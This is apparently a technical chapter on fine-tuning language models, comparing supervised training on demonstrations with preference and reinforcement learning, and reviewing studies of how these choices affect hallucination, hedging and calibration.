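Stiennon and colleagues ran this kind of test on real summaries. They took pairs of summaries from the same model, so that nobody could predict the labellers' choices just by knowing which model was better. Then they counted how often the labellers chose the summary that a supervised model had found more probable, and compared this with their reward model and with a second labeller. The supervised model and the reward model both had 6.7 billion parameters. The percentages show how often each method agreed with a labeller:

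| Source of both summaries | Supervised model's probability | Reward model | Second labeller | Choosing the longer summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small supervised model, Reddit | 61.9 | 70.8 | 68.6 | 54.4 |
| Large supervised model, Reddit | 54.3 | 69.7 | 70.8 | 56.9 |
| Large feedback model, Reddit | 47.3 | 62.3 | 60.4 | 55.8 |
| Large supervised model, news | 47.6 | 66.5 | 66.9 | 62.4 |

Probability predicted the labellers' preferences fairly well for the weakest model's summaries, likely because some of them were garbled and garbled text is improbable. For the feedback model's summaries, it did no better than chance. The reward model did about as well as a second labeller throughout. The labellers also agreed with each other less about the feedback model's summaries, so those preferences were harder to predict by any method.

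Length explains part of the failure. On the Reddit pairs, the supervised model gave the shorter summary the higher probability 70% to 74% of the time, because every extra token lowers a text's log-probability. The labellers tended to prefer longer summaries. Correcting for length might have helped, but it probably would not have closed the gap with the reward model, which also did much better than choosing by length alone.

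The supervised models' rankings were fairly consistent with each other. Two of the models, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, ranked about 90% of the Reddit pairs the same way, and both tended to rank summaries higher when they copied more from the post. They had learned something stable about how likely a text is, but this wasn't what the labellers cared about.

#### Larger models

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) tested whether this would change with scale, using models of up to 52 billion parameters. Some models learned by imitating good answers, and the researchers ranked new answers by the probability these models gave them. Others learned to give the better answer in each pair a higher score, a method the researchers called ranked preference modelling. The models trained on ranked pairs were much better at ranking,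 and they often improved faster as they grew.

When each answer was simply right or wrong, however, as with computer code that passes or fails its tests, training a model to tell good answers from bad gave about the same results as imitation. This makes sense if good demonstrators would hardly ever write a wrong answer, because a low probability from the imitating model is then a decent sign that an answer is wrong. Style is a matter of degree, and a competent writer might well produce either the better or the worse answer.

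These results are from 2021, on models much less capable than today's. More recent work on summaries by Swamy and colleagues supports the same conclusion, though they compared reward models with models trained by DPO instead of SFT. All of these tests measure how well a model ranks answers, not how well it writes them. In the example, SFT on plain demonstrations produces a model that always writes the way readers like, but it might be useless for deciding which of two ornate answers is less bad.

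#### Training on the winners

A simple way to use a set of comparisons is to discard the rejected answers and run SFT on the preferred ones. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) did this with OPT-350M, a small model from Meta, and a public collection of comparisons from Anthropic. The rejected answers also became more probable during training, and stayed about as probable as the preferred ones, although the model never trained on them.

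The two answers in a preference pair address the same question and usually share a format and many of the same words, so training on one raises the probability of both. Perfect SFT would eventually separate them if the preferred answers shared a distinct style. In a collection like Anthropic's, however, the preferred answer is only the better of two that a model wrote. It may be worse than the rejected answer in another pair, so keeping only the preferred answers can discard good ones.

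Another experiment on Anthropic's comparisons suggests that this matters in practice. Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *InverseRLignment*, found that SFT on the preferred answers brought negligible improvement, as measured by other groups' published reward models. SFT on GPT-4's answers to similar prompts did much better.

Hong and colleagues added a term to the SFT loss that lowers the odds of the rejected answer relative to the preferred one. Their method takes a single stage of training and needs no reference model, but it is a form of preference training because it needs the rejected answers. Readers benefit only when the gap between the two answers' probabilities widens, so raising the preferred answer's probability is not enough by itself.

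### Putting the ranking in the prompt

Developers can keep the SFT loss and state the preference in the training text. In *Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback* (2023), Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel turned comparisons into training examples that contained both answers, with phrases marking one as good and the other as bad. After training, they asked the model for a good answer. Human judges preferred their models to both SFT and RLHF baselines on summaries and dialogue.

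In *SteerLM*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) at NVIDIA trained one model on numerical human ratings of qualities such as helpfulness, humour and toxicity, and used it to rate a larger set of demonstrations. They then ran SFT on the demonstrations with these ratings in the prompts. A user of the finished model can ask for high quality and low humour, or the reverse. People and automatic judges preferred its answers to those of several RLHF-trained models of the time.

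The plain and ornate answers show why this can work. Suppose a reader compares each demonstration with its counterpart, and developers label it "good" if the reader chooses it. A plain answer gets the label 90% of the time and an ornate one 10%. An SFT model that fits the labelled data perfectly will then write plainly, when the prompt asks for a good answer, with probability

$$P(\text{plain} \mid \text{good}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1} = 69\%$$

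This is again the result of RLHF with $\beta = 1$. The model has learned the readers' preference entirely through supervised training, but each demonstration is labeled with one reader's judgment. Unlike filtering, labeling also lets the model learn from the rejected answers, which may contain useful facts.

The method can distinguish styles only as finely as its labels do. With a single good-or-bad label, the share of plain answers stays at 69% until someone collects finer ratings, whereas an RLHF developer can reach 95% from the same comparisons by lowering $\beta$. Developers could estimate finer ratings with a model, as the SteerLM team did, but that model does the job of a reward model. Developers may also be tempted to request a combination of scores that hardly any demonstration has, such as perfect marks for everything. The model then has to extrapolate, and the result may be wrong.

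### Treating demonstrations as the better answers

Labels still require someone to judge answers. Other methods avoid this by assuming that a demonstration is better than whatever the model would have written. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduces one such method, called SPIN. The model answers each prompt in the demonstration data. A loss much like DPO's then treats the demonstration as the preferred answer and the model's answer as the rejected one. After a round of training, the new model writes new answers and the process repeats.

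Chen and colleagues took a model that had already been through SFT and raised its average score on a set of standard benchmarks from 58.1 to 63.2 without any new human data. The model could therefore still learn a good deal from the demonstrations after the first round of SFT.

But SPIN only imitates the demonstrators more thoroughly, so it can't learn a preference they don't show. In the example, a model writes plainly 20% of the time after perfect SFT. A plain demonstration beats an ornate answer in 16% of the pairs, and an ornate demonstration beats a plain answer in another 16%, so the two cancel out. If the model started at 50% plain, ornate demonstrations would beat its plain answers in 40% of pairs and the reverse would happen in only 10%. Training would then make it more ornate, even though readers prefer plain writing. Chen and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, the process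 settles only when the model's distribution matches the demonstrators', which here means 20% plain.

The assumption is also sometimes false. A good model may write a better answer than a contractor, as Meta's researchers suspected of Llama 2, and SPIN would then train it to do worse. *Self-Rewarding PPO* reports that applying SPIN to an SFT version of Mistral-7B lowered its average across four tests from 30.0 to 28.3, although the paper's text describes SPIN as an improvement. The model improved on one of the two measures of instruction following but did worse in maths and conversation.

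#### Learning who wrote the answer

Sun and van der Schaar used demonstrations to train a separate reward model. Sun had earlier considered methods that minimise the KL divergence in the opposite direction from SFT, which would let the model specialise. These methods require knowing how probable the demonstrators would find each of the model's answers, which nobody knows. The usual way round this is to train a second network, a discriminator $D$, to tell demonstrations from the model's answers. If it does this as well as possible, its output gives the missing ratio:

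$$\log \frac{D(y \mid x)}{1 - D(y \mid x)} = \log \frac{\pi_E(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

Developers can use this quantity as a reward, which is high for answers that the demonstrators give more often than the model does. As with SPIN, though, training on this reward leads the model back to the demonstrators' distribution, and a model that couldn't reproduce both styles would tend to produce the ornate one because it is more common.

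Sun and van der Schaar point out a more practical difficulty. When GPT-4 writes the demonstrations and a small model writes the other answers, a discriminator can tell them apart by a frequently used verb or a formatting habit. It may learn to identify which model wrote an answer, with little regard to the answer's quality. A model trained to score well with this discriminator would pick up GPT-4's mannerisms.

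Their solution is to leave the demonstrations out of this step. They first run SFT on the demonstrations. Then they train the reward model to tell the SFT model's answers from those of the model before SFT. Both sets come from nearly the same network, so the differences between them should mostly be what the demonstrations taught. For the tests, they used the reward model to pick the best of several answers from the SFT model, with GPT-4 as the judge:

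| Task and method | Wins against one answer from the SFT model | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, reward from demonstrations | 67.7% | 14.7% | 17.6% |
| Harmlessness, reward from human comparisons | 48.6% | 26.0% | 25.4% |
| Helpfulness, reward from demonstrations | 93.2% | 3.9% | 2.9% |
| Helpfulness, reward from human comparisons | 94.3% | 3.6% | 2.1% |

In a direct contest, the reward learned from demonstrations beat the reward learned from comparisons on harmlessness, 42% to 23%, and did slightly worse on helpfulness, 32% to 38%. This is a good result for a method that used no comparisons, but GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and judged the contest, so a reward model that gave higher scores to GPT-4's style would have had an advantage. The models were also small, GPT-2 for one task and a 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma for the other. GPT-4 had itself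 been trained with RLHF, so its answers were closer to the curated demonstrations in the example than to the mixed ones.

#### Going further in the same direction

*Self-Rewarding PPO* gets a reward from the same two models without training a discriminator. The reward for an answer is

$$r(x, y) = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)}$$

and PPO then trains the SFT model further on new prompts. A perfect discriminator between the two models' answers would give exactly this reward, so the method and Sun and van der Schaar's have the same ideal.

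The method uses the base model in place of $\pi_0$, the unknown term for the writers' habits in the earlier formula. It treats an answer as good if SFT made it more likely, so it pushes the model further in whatever direction SFT moved it. Suppose the base model writes plainly 10% of the time and SFT raises that to 20%. If the KL penalty is relative to the SFT model and $\beta$ is 0.5, one of the settings in the study, the ideal result is 56% plain. But if the base model writes plainly half the time and SFT lowers that to 20%, the same method reduces the plain share to under 2%. The readers prefer plain answers in both cases, but the result depends on how often the base model wrote plainly before SFT.

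The tests used a standard collection of instruction data as demonstrations, which had probably moved the models in a useful direction. Mistral-7B's average score rose from 30.0 after SFT to 32.4. Llama 3 8B's score on following exact instructions rose from 28.4% to 41.5%, while PPO with a public reward model trained on comparisons reached only 31.1%. But its score on graduate-level science questions with worked reasoning fell from 25.7% to 18.3%. The method does worse when the base model is weak, the demonstrations are poor, or SFT has overfitted to them, because the reward then points in a bad direction.

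Another problem was that the model's answers grew longer and longer in an early version, which gave a reward after every token, because nearly every token added to the total. The team fixed this by giving the whole reward at the end of the answer. The total is the same either way, so the fix changes how PPO assigns credit but does not remove the incentive to write more.

The results suggest that some of the problem remained, since longer answers probably account for a good part of the gains on AlpacaEval, in which a language model compares answers with those of a fixed opponent. Mistral-7B's win rate rose from 4.6% to 13.2%, but only from 9.0% to 12.5% with a correction for length. In another run, Llama's win rate rose from 14.3% to 23.5%, but with the correction it fell from 19.7% to 19.2%.

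#### Rewarding similarity

Another way to get a reward is to measure how similar the model's answer is to the demonstration. In *RLSR*, Wang, Wong and Belkin (2025) had a model write eight answers to each prompt. A separate network turned each answer and the demonstration into vectors (lists of numbers) that represent their meaning. The reward for an answer was the cosine similarity between its vector and the demonstration's, which is highest when the two point in the same direction. Using this reward assumes that answers closer in meaning to the demonstration are better.

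With Qwen2.5-7B and 100,000 demonstrations, the method reached a win rate of 26.3% on AlpacaEval, against 21.0% for SFT. Running SFT first raised this to 30.7%. The reward penalizes rewording less than the SFT loss does, so an answer that says the same thing in different words still scores well. This addresses Stiennon's complaint about synonyms, as long as the similarity network distinguishes "March" from "May".

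The benchmark results were more mixed than the win rates. The new method beat SFT on 9 to 16 of 18 tests, depending on the model, the data and the network that measured similarity. Often it won because it had changed the model less. On a broad multiple-choice exam, SFT on one dataset lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score from 65.4 to 57.0, while the new method left it at 65.0. But on a coding test where SFT raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 56.7 to 65.2, the new method with the smaller similarity network left it at 56.7. Wang and colleagues also used a learning rate at least ten times as high for SFT, so the two methods differed in more than the kind of reward.

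This reward can push the model toward the more common style in the demonstrations, even when readers prefer the other. Suppose 20% of the demonstrations are plain and 80% are ornate, and an answer scores 1 if it matches the demonstration's style and 0.6 if it doesn't. The model can't predict which style a given demonstration will have, so a plain answer earns $0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.68$ on average, and an ornate one earns 0.92. With a small KL penalty, the model learns to write ornately nearly all the time, which is further from what readers want than SFT, which produces plain answers 20% of the time. If the similarity network ignores style, both styles earn the same reward, and the model keeps the style it started with.

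#### When the writer is also the reader

The assumption that demonstrations are better than the model's own answers is much safer when the same person writes the demonstrations and reads the results. Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024) relied on this in DITTO, the method introduced in *Show, Don't Tell*. A user writes fewer than ten examples of, say, their own emails. Training ranks these above anything the model writes, and ranks answers from later versions of the model above those from earlier versions. The number of comparisons therefore grows quickly without the user making any.

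DITTO's win rates were on average 19 percentage points higher than those of SFT, prompting with examples and other self-play methods in tests on news articles, emails and blog posts, and in a study with 16 participants. The difference between writers and readers that caused the problem in the plain-and-ornate example is mostly absent here, because someone who writes an email in their own style has in effect chosen it over the model's usual style. The method still can't determine which features of the email the writer cares about, and if they would rather read something better than they can write, it will still imitate their writing.

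## Whether demonstrations can teach how much to hedge

Whether an answer is plain doesn't depend on which model learns from it, but how much it should hedge depends on how accurate that model is on the topic. A model that is nearly always right about capital cities and usually wrong about the directors of obscure films should state the capitals flatly and express doubt about the directors. People who write demonstrations know how sure they are themselves, but not how sure the model should be.

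Gao (2021), in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, blamed poor calibration (a mismatch between how confident a model sounds and how often it is right) on demonstrators who know more than the model. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made this problem the focus of a 2023 talk on hallucination, the tendency of language models to make up facts. Goldberg (2023) set out the argument at more length in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* and concluded that some questions require reinforcement learning.

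### Four kinds of demonstration

Goldberg asked why imitating good answers shouldn't be enough. He was unconvinced by the common argument that SFT penalises harmless differences in wording, because SFT works well in practice. He took the argument from negative feedback more seriously. Demonstrators choose what the model sees, so a careless or hostile one can leave it with a false idea by withholding the examples that would correct it. For instance, if every demonstrated question has a true premise, the model may never learn that it can challenge a premise. A learner that proposes its own answers and is told which are wrong can't be misled in this way, as long as the teacher tells the truth.

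That is an argument about the worst case, and few demonstrators are out to deceive. Schulman's argument applies even to careful, honest ones. It concerns questions that the model has to answer from memory, as opposed to requests for a story or for a summary of a text in the prompt. Either the model picked up the fact in pretraining or it didn't, and either the demonstrator states the answer or admits to not knowing it:

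| | Demonstrator states the answer | Demonstrator says "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Model knows the fact | Learns to use what it knows | Learns needless doubt |
| Model doesn't know the fact | Learns to make things up | Learns to admit ignorance |

The Decoder's report on the talk gives Schulman's example of a demonstration that asks for the title of the Han Solo spin-off film and answers "Solo". If the model never saw that fact in pretraining, SFT still raises the probability of "Solo". The model might simply memorise the pair, which does no harm but doesn't help with other questions. Or it might learn more generally to produce a likely-sounding title when asked for one, in which case a correct demonstration has taught it to make things up.

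The same problem arises when another model writes the demonstrations. Goldberg predicted that open models trained on ChatGPT's answers would make up facts when they lacked information that ChatGPT had, and would decline questions they could have answered because ChatGPT had declined them.

Goldberg uses "reinforcement learning" to mean any method in which something outside the model scores the model's own answers, so rejection sampling would count. His argument therefore supports the view that feedback on a model's own outputs is what matters, whether or not that feedback is a human preference.

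### What a scoring rule adds

Suppose that training scores the model's answers, with +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −3 for a wrong answer. If the model's best answer is right with probability $p$, then answering earns on average

$$p \times 1 + (1 - p) \times (-3) = 4p - 3$$

which is above zero only when $p$ is above 75%. On questions where the model is right 90% of the time, answering earns 0.6 on average, and training reinforces it. Where the model is right 60% of the time, answering loses 0.6, and training makes "I don't know" more likely. The rule suits a model that knows a great deal and one that knows very little, and whoever applies it needs to know only whether each answer is correct. With a penalty of $\lambda$ the threshold is $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, so a developer who wants the model to be 90% sure can set the penalty at 9.

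The rule can't create self-knowledge. Unless something inside the model already distinguishes the questions it gets right from those it gets wrong, training can only make it hedge more or less on all questions. Schulman thought models could make this distinction, at least for simple questions. A model may also never say "I don't know", and reinforcement learning can't promote an answer the model never gives. Goldberg suggested teaching the phrase with some demonstrations beforehand. In Schulman's similar division, demonstrations teach a model how to express doubt, and reinforcement learning teaches it when to do so.

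Ordinary RLHF doesn't use a rule like this. Its reward comes from comparisons, and Schulman complained that a ranking gives no effective signal of how much better one answer is than another. If judges prefer a correct answer to "I don't know" 95% of the time, and "I don't know" to a wrong answer 95% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula makes both gaps in score about 2.9. Leaving the KL penalty aside, answering then has the higher expected reward whenever the model is more than 50% sure. For a threshold of 75%, the gap between "I don't know" and a wrong answer has to be three times the gap between a correct answer and "I don't know". That would happen if judges preferred the correct answer to "I don't know" only 73% of the time and the other preference stayed at 95%. So the threshold depends on how consistently judges choose, which may have little to do with how much harm a wrong answer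 does.

Judges also miss errors. If they catch only half of the wrong answers and score the rest as correct, the +1, 0, −3 rule rewards the model for answering whenever it is more than 50% confident, instead of 75%. If they catch only a quarter, a wrong answer earns 0 on average, the same as abstaining, so the model does best by answering every question. Schulman acknowledged the problem when he described what RLHF rewards as "what's convincing, what sounds right".

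### The objection from InstructGPT

A commenter on Goldberg's post pointed out that OpenAI's results seemed to contradict the idea that SFT teaches models to fabricate and RLHF corrects this. *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, OpenAI's January 2022 post, reports that labellers found invented information in 41.4% of GPT-3's answers, 17.2% of InstructGPT's and only 7.8% of the SFT models'.

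Those figures combine three sizes of model. Another commenter replied that Ouyang and colleagues also chart the results by size in an appendix, and read the chart as showing that SFT did better only at 175 billion parameters, and only by a modest margin. That reading is hard to reconcile with the combined figures, because if the three sizes counted equally and SFT was no better at the two smaller ones, SFT's lead at 175 billion would have to be at least 28 percentage points. Even if the reply is right, SFT did better at the largest size, which is the one most users would want.

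A better answer is that the labellers counted inventions on closed-domain tasks, such as summarizing a text, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt. The demonstrator and the model can both see the text, so neither knows anything relevant that the other doesn't. Goldberg excluded such tasks from his argument and thought SFT was very effective for them. The numbers are still evidence against any broad claim that RLHF reduces fabrication, since it seems to have brought some back on these tasks.

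TruthfulQA comes closer to testing the argument. It is a set of 817 short questions, many of them inviting a popular myth, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. An answer like "I have no comment" counts as true but not as informative. Ouyang and colleagues' largest models scored as follows:

| Model (175 billion parameters) | True | True and informative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 28.4% | 25.1% |
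| SFT | 51.5% | 27.1% |
| RLHF | 75.5% | 75.2% |
| RLHF with pretraining text mixed in (InstructGPT) | 71.2% | 68.9% |

SFT made the model's answers true far more often, but hardly any of the improvement came from answers that were also informative. The share of answers that were both true and informative stayed at 25% to 27% across all three sizes of SFT model. Schulman would predict roughly this of models that have learned to be noncommittal without learning when to be. The result isn't conclusive, because a model can do badly on TruthfulQA by repeating myths it learned in pretraining as well as by guessing. The advantage of RLHF depended on model size. At 1.3 billion parameters, InstructGPT gave true and informative answers 28.5% of the time, barely more than the SFT model's 26.7%.

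### Training on facts the model doesn't know

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the argument directly. To find out what the base version of Google's PaLM 2-S knew, they asked it each question with ten different sets of example questions in the prompt. Each time, they took the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples. If none of the 170 answers was correct, they classed the fact as unknown. They sorted the known facts by how reliably the model produced them, then fine-tuned it on different mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on new questions.

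The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When training stopped at the best point, usually after five to ten passes through the data, the model had learned few of them, and they had done no harm. Removing them from the data made almost no difference. The damage came with longer training. These are the results of fine-tuning on one kind of fact at a time, with accuracy in per cent:

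| Facts in the fine-tuning data | All test questions, best stopping point | All test questions, after 50 passes | Facts the base model always got right, after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable answer always correct | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.4 |
| Most probable answer sometimes correct | 43.6 | 43.2 | 97.5 |
| Correct only in random samples | 39.2 | 35.4 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 55.8 |

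The unknown facts were all true, but a model that had thoroughly learned them wrongly answered almost half of the questions it had always answered correctly before.

A simple regression summarised the effect across all the mixtures:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples, and the other two counts cover only those the model has learned. If half of the data are unknown facts, learning them all should lower accuracy by about 4.2 points. In the run with that mixture, accuracy fell by the same amount, from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% after 50 passes. Learning unknown facts also lowered accuracy on kinds of question missing from the training data. For example, training on the locations of obscure places could make the model worse at naming company founders.

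Gekhman and colleagues think the model learned to give answers with no basis in what it knows. Schulman's claim is similar, but he predicted that a model would guess when it doesn't know the answer, whereas they found errors on facts the model did know. Those errors might arise simply because learning new facts damages a network's knowledge of old ones. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that newly learned answers became more probable even in unrelated contexts, which fits this explanation.

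Their results also only partly answer Goldberg. If unknown facts do no harm until late in training, developers can stop early or leave those facts out, and neither step needs reinforcement learning. Meta took the second approach with Llama 3, matching the fine-tuning examples to what the model had learned in pretraining. Stopping early is harder when a model learns many tasks at once, because each may have a different best stopping point. People preferred InstructGPT's SFT model after 16 passes, but that number may not have been best for its factual accuracy. The study used one model and questions with short answers, which limits how far its results generalise.

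### What a model says when it doesn't know

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, looked at the behaviour Schulman had actually described. They reasoned that when a model can't work out the right answer to a training question, it can still reduce its loss by learning what sort of answer such questions tend to get. The best it can do is a blind guess that ignores the question:

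$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{unfamiliar}} L(P, s_i)$$

where $s_i$ is the demonstrated answer or, in reinforcement learning, the reward. In SFT, the blind guess is the mix of answers in the unfamiliar examples. Kang and colleagues predicted that a model would fall back on it whenever a new question was unfamiliar.

To check, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on four-option multiple-choice questions. In one version of the data, the correct answer to unfamiliar questions was B half the time and C the other half. On familiar test questions, the model chose sensibly among all four options. As the questions became less familiar, its predictions moved towards an even split between B and C.

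They then trained three models on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. The first was trained on the correct answer to every question, and it increasingly gave wrong answers to unfamiliar test questions. The second was trained to answer "I don't know" to the unfamiliar training questions, and it increasingly did so on unfamiliar test questions. The third was trained with just as many "I don't know" labels, but the researchers assigned them without regard to familiarity. It answered "I don't know" about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

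The last two models provide the best evidence on Schulman's argument. Both were trained on the same number of admissions of ignorance, so both learned to make them, but only the model whose demonstrations matched its own knowledge learned when to make them. Ordinary demonstrators say "I don't know" based on their own ignorance or a style guide, much as the researchers assigned the labels without regard to familiarity.

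Kang and colleagues also ran the experiment with PPO, and the results show that reinforcement learning does not by itself teach a model to admit ignorance. A correct answer scored +2 and a wrong one −3. When "I don't know" also scored −3, the model guessed at unfamiliar questions, because a guess is sometimes right. When "I don't know" scored 0, the model learned to say it. The algorithm was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the scoring rule.

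### Writing demonstrations to match the model

Goldberg argues that SFT can't teach honesty because we don't know which facts the model has learned. Gekhman and Kang found this out by testing models with questions. Developers who do the same can write demonstrations that fall only in the two good cells of the table.

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) did something similar before Schulman's talk, in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*. They measured how often GPT-3 was right on various types of arithmetic problem, then used SFT to teach it to state those rates as its confidence in its answers. The stated confidence remained moderately well calibrated on new types of problem. In *R-Tuning* (2023), Zhang, Diao and colleagues compared a model's own answers with the correct ones, then added to each demonstration a statement that the model was sure or unsure, depending on whether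 its answer had matched. They found that the ability to decline questions carried over to other tasks. Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) used similar data in *Alignment for Honesty*. They also measured how often a model declined questions it had previously answered correctly, which is a sensible check because a model can avoid every error by never answering.

Gekhman and colleagues tried the remedy on their half-known, half-unknown mixture. They replaced the answer to every unknown question with "I don't know":

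| Fine-tuning data | Questions answered | Accuracy on those answered |
|---|---|---|
| True answers, best stopping point | 100% | 43.0% |
| True answers, after 50 passes | 100% | 38.8% |
| "I don't know" for unknown facts, best stopping point | 58.7% | 61.8% |
| "I don't know" for unknown facts, after 50 passes | 55.6% | 61.8% |

Longer training no longer lowered accuracy, and the model was much more reliable when it did answer. But at the best stopping point, it correctly answered 36% of all the questions, down from 43%, while its wrong answers fell from 57% to 22%. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much errors matter. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, the relabelled model gains 14 points per 100 questions and the original loses 14. If a wrong answer loses three points, even the relabelled model loses about 30, and a model that always said "I don't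 know" would score higher.

The reason is that the labels already contain a threshold. Gekhman and colleagues wrote "I don't know" only when all 170 attempts had failed, so they taught the model to answer whenever it had any real chance of being right. For a threshold of 75%, they could have written "I don't know" for every fact that the model got right less than 75% of the time. SFT can therefore teach a chosen degree of caution, but developers have to choose it before they write the data, and probe the model carefully enough to apply it. Sorting the facts into categories in this study took more than 15 million answers from the model.

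So Goldberg was wrong that honesty requires reinforcement learning in the usual sense. By his own broad definition, though, these methods are a borderline case of it, because the model answers, something checks the answers against the truth, and the result determines what the model learns. The loss is the ordinary SFT loss, but the demonstrations now depend on the model. Developers therefore can't freely reuse them across models, because "I don't know" labels made for a small model would teach needless doubt to a larger one that knows more.

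The remedy is also much easier to apply to short answers. A biography of a minor politician might contain 20 facts, of which the model can state 12 correctly. The right demonstration would include only those 12, and someone would have to write a different one for every model. This is partly why Kang and colleagues used reinforcement learning for long answers.

### How preference training has fared

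InstructGPT sometimes hedged unnecessarily, even after reinforcement learning. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately, listed factors such as the density of the ball, and mentioned the destruction of the pumpkin as one of several possible outcomes. Ouyang and colleagues thought the pumpkin would very likely explode. They attributed such hedging partly to the instruction that labellers reward humility. This instruction may have led labellers to favour hedged answers in general, and the reward model would then have learned to do the same.

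Another example shows that hedging doesn't make an answer honest. When a user asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT said that there was no clear answer, but that some experts believe eating a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. The model had learned cautious wording and used it to cite imaginary experts. Ouyang and colleagues chose both answers to illustrate mistakes, so the answers don't show how common the problem was. They attributed the sock answer to a lack of training prompts with false premises, which is Goldberg's point about withheld examples.

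Other reward models have the opposite bias. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) report in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* that reward models tended to score answers higher when they came with a statement of high confidence, whether or not the answers were good. A model trained on such a reward learns to sound sure. Together, the two findings suggest that comparisons teach whatever tone the judges like, and that they teach calibration only if the judges check the facts and reward caution when it is warranted.

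There is also evidence that a model's own probabilities become less informative after fine-tuning. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI compared the probabilities GPT-4 gave to its answers on a multiple-choice exam with how often those answers were right. The average discrepancy was 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 after fine-tuning. The fine-tuning included more than RLHF, so the comparison doesn't show which stage caused the increase. It also covers only the model's probabilities, which users never see, and not the words it uses to express doubt.

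Some loss of calibration follows from the mathematics of RLHF. Suppose a calibrated model gives answer A with probability 70% and answer B with 30%, on questions where A is right 70% of the time. Suppose also that the reward model has no further information about which answer is right and scores A higher by 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, the ideal RLHF model multiplies the odds of A by $e^2$, or about 7.4, and gives A 95% of the time. It is right more often, 68% of the time against 58%, because it gives the likelier answer more often. But anyone who reads its probabilities as confidence will see 95% confidence in an answer that is right only 70% of the time.

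### Rewards for calibration

Since the scoring rule matters so much, researchers have tried designing one for the purpose. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) do this in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, with a method they call RLCR. The model answers a question and states a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $c = 1$ for a correct answer and $c = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

The first term rewards being right, and the second penalises confidence that doesn't fit the outcome. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the average reward is

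$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2$$

The derivative of the expected reward with respect to $q$ is $2(p - q)$, so the model does best to state $q = p$, which earns it $p^2$ on average. A model that is right 60% of the time earns an average of 0.36 by stating 60% confidence and only 0.20 by claiming certainty. Because $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right, so it can't increase its reward by giving bad answers and being honest about them. Damani and colleagues report that training with this reward made models much better calibrated than rewarding correctness alone, with little or no loss of accuracy.

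This reward requires a way to check answers but no human comparisons. It also improves on the "I don't know" labels because nobody has to choose a threshold in advance. A user who sees "60%" can decide whether that is good enough.

For longer texts, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) reward usefulness to a reader in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*. Their model writes a paragraph with phrases that express confidence, such as an estimated 30% chance that something is true. A simulated reader then uses the paragraph to answer related questions with probabilities, and the model gets a higher reward when those probabilities are well calibrated. The researchers first use SFT to teach the model to write such phrases, then reinforcement learning to teach it which ones to use, as Schulman had proposed.

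Kang and colleagues gave +2 for each true fact in a biography or plot summary and −3 for each false one, so a fact was worth including only if the model was at least 60% sure of it. Checking facts was too slow to do during training, and they trained reward models to predict the scores. These turned out to have the very problem they were meant to solve. A reward model that had learned from GPT-3.5's answers had seen high scores for facts it couldn't verify, and it went on to give high scores to unfamiliar claims in general. The researchers got better results from a reward model trained on answers from Llama 2 7B, the base model they used for everything else. When that model wrote about something unfamiliar it was usually wrong, so the reward model learned to distrust unfamiliar claims. The share of facts that were true came out as follows:

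| Training | Biographies | Plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on ordinary demonstrations | 47% | 45% |
| PPO, reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers | 53% | 54% |
| PPO, reward model trained on Llama 2 7B's answers | 64% | 80% |

The best PPO model stated about as many true facts as the SFT model or more, so it wasn't just saying less. Asked about *Sam and Friends*, an early puppet show, the SFT model described a small yellow dog who lived with a boy named Jimmy. The PPO model called it a series of short films featuring puppets, which is shorter and mostly right. But the SFT model was trained on ordinary demonstrations, and nobody compared the PPO model with one fine-tuned on demonstrations fitted to what the model knew.

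Whatever the training method, developers tend to choose the version of a model that scores best on standard tests. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that most of these tests reward guessing. If a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, guessing scores better on average than saying "I don't know", even when the model has only a 5% chance of being right. The paper proposes that tests state a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A threshold of 75% gives the penalty of 3 used above.

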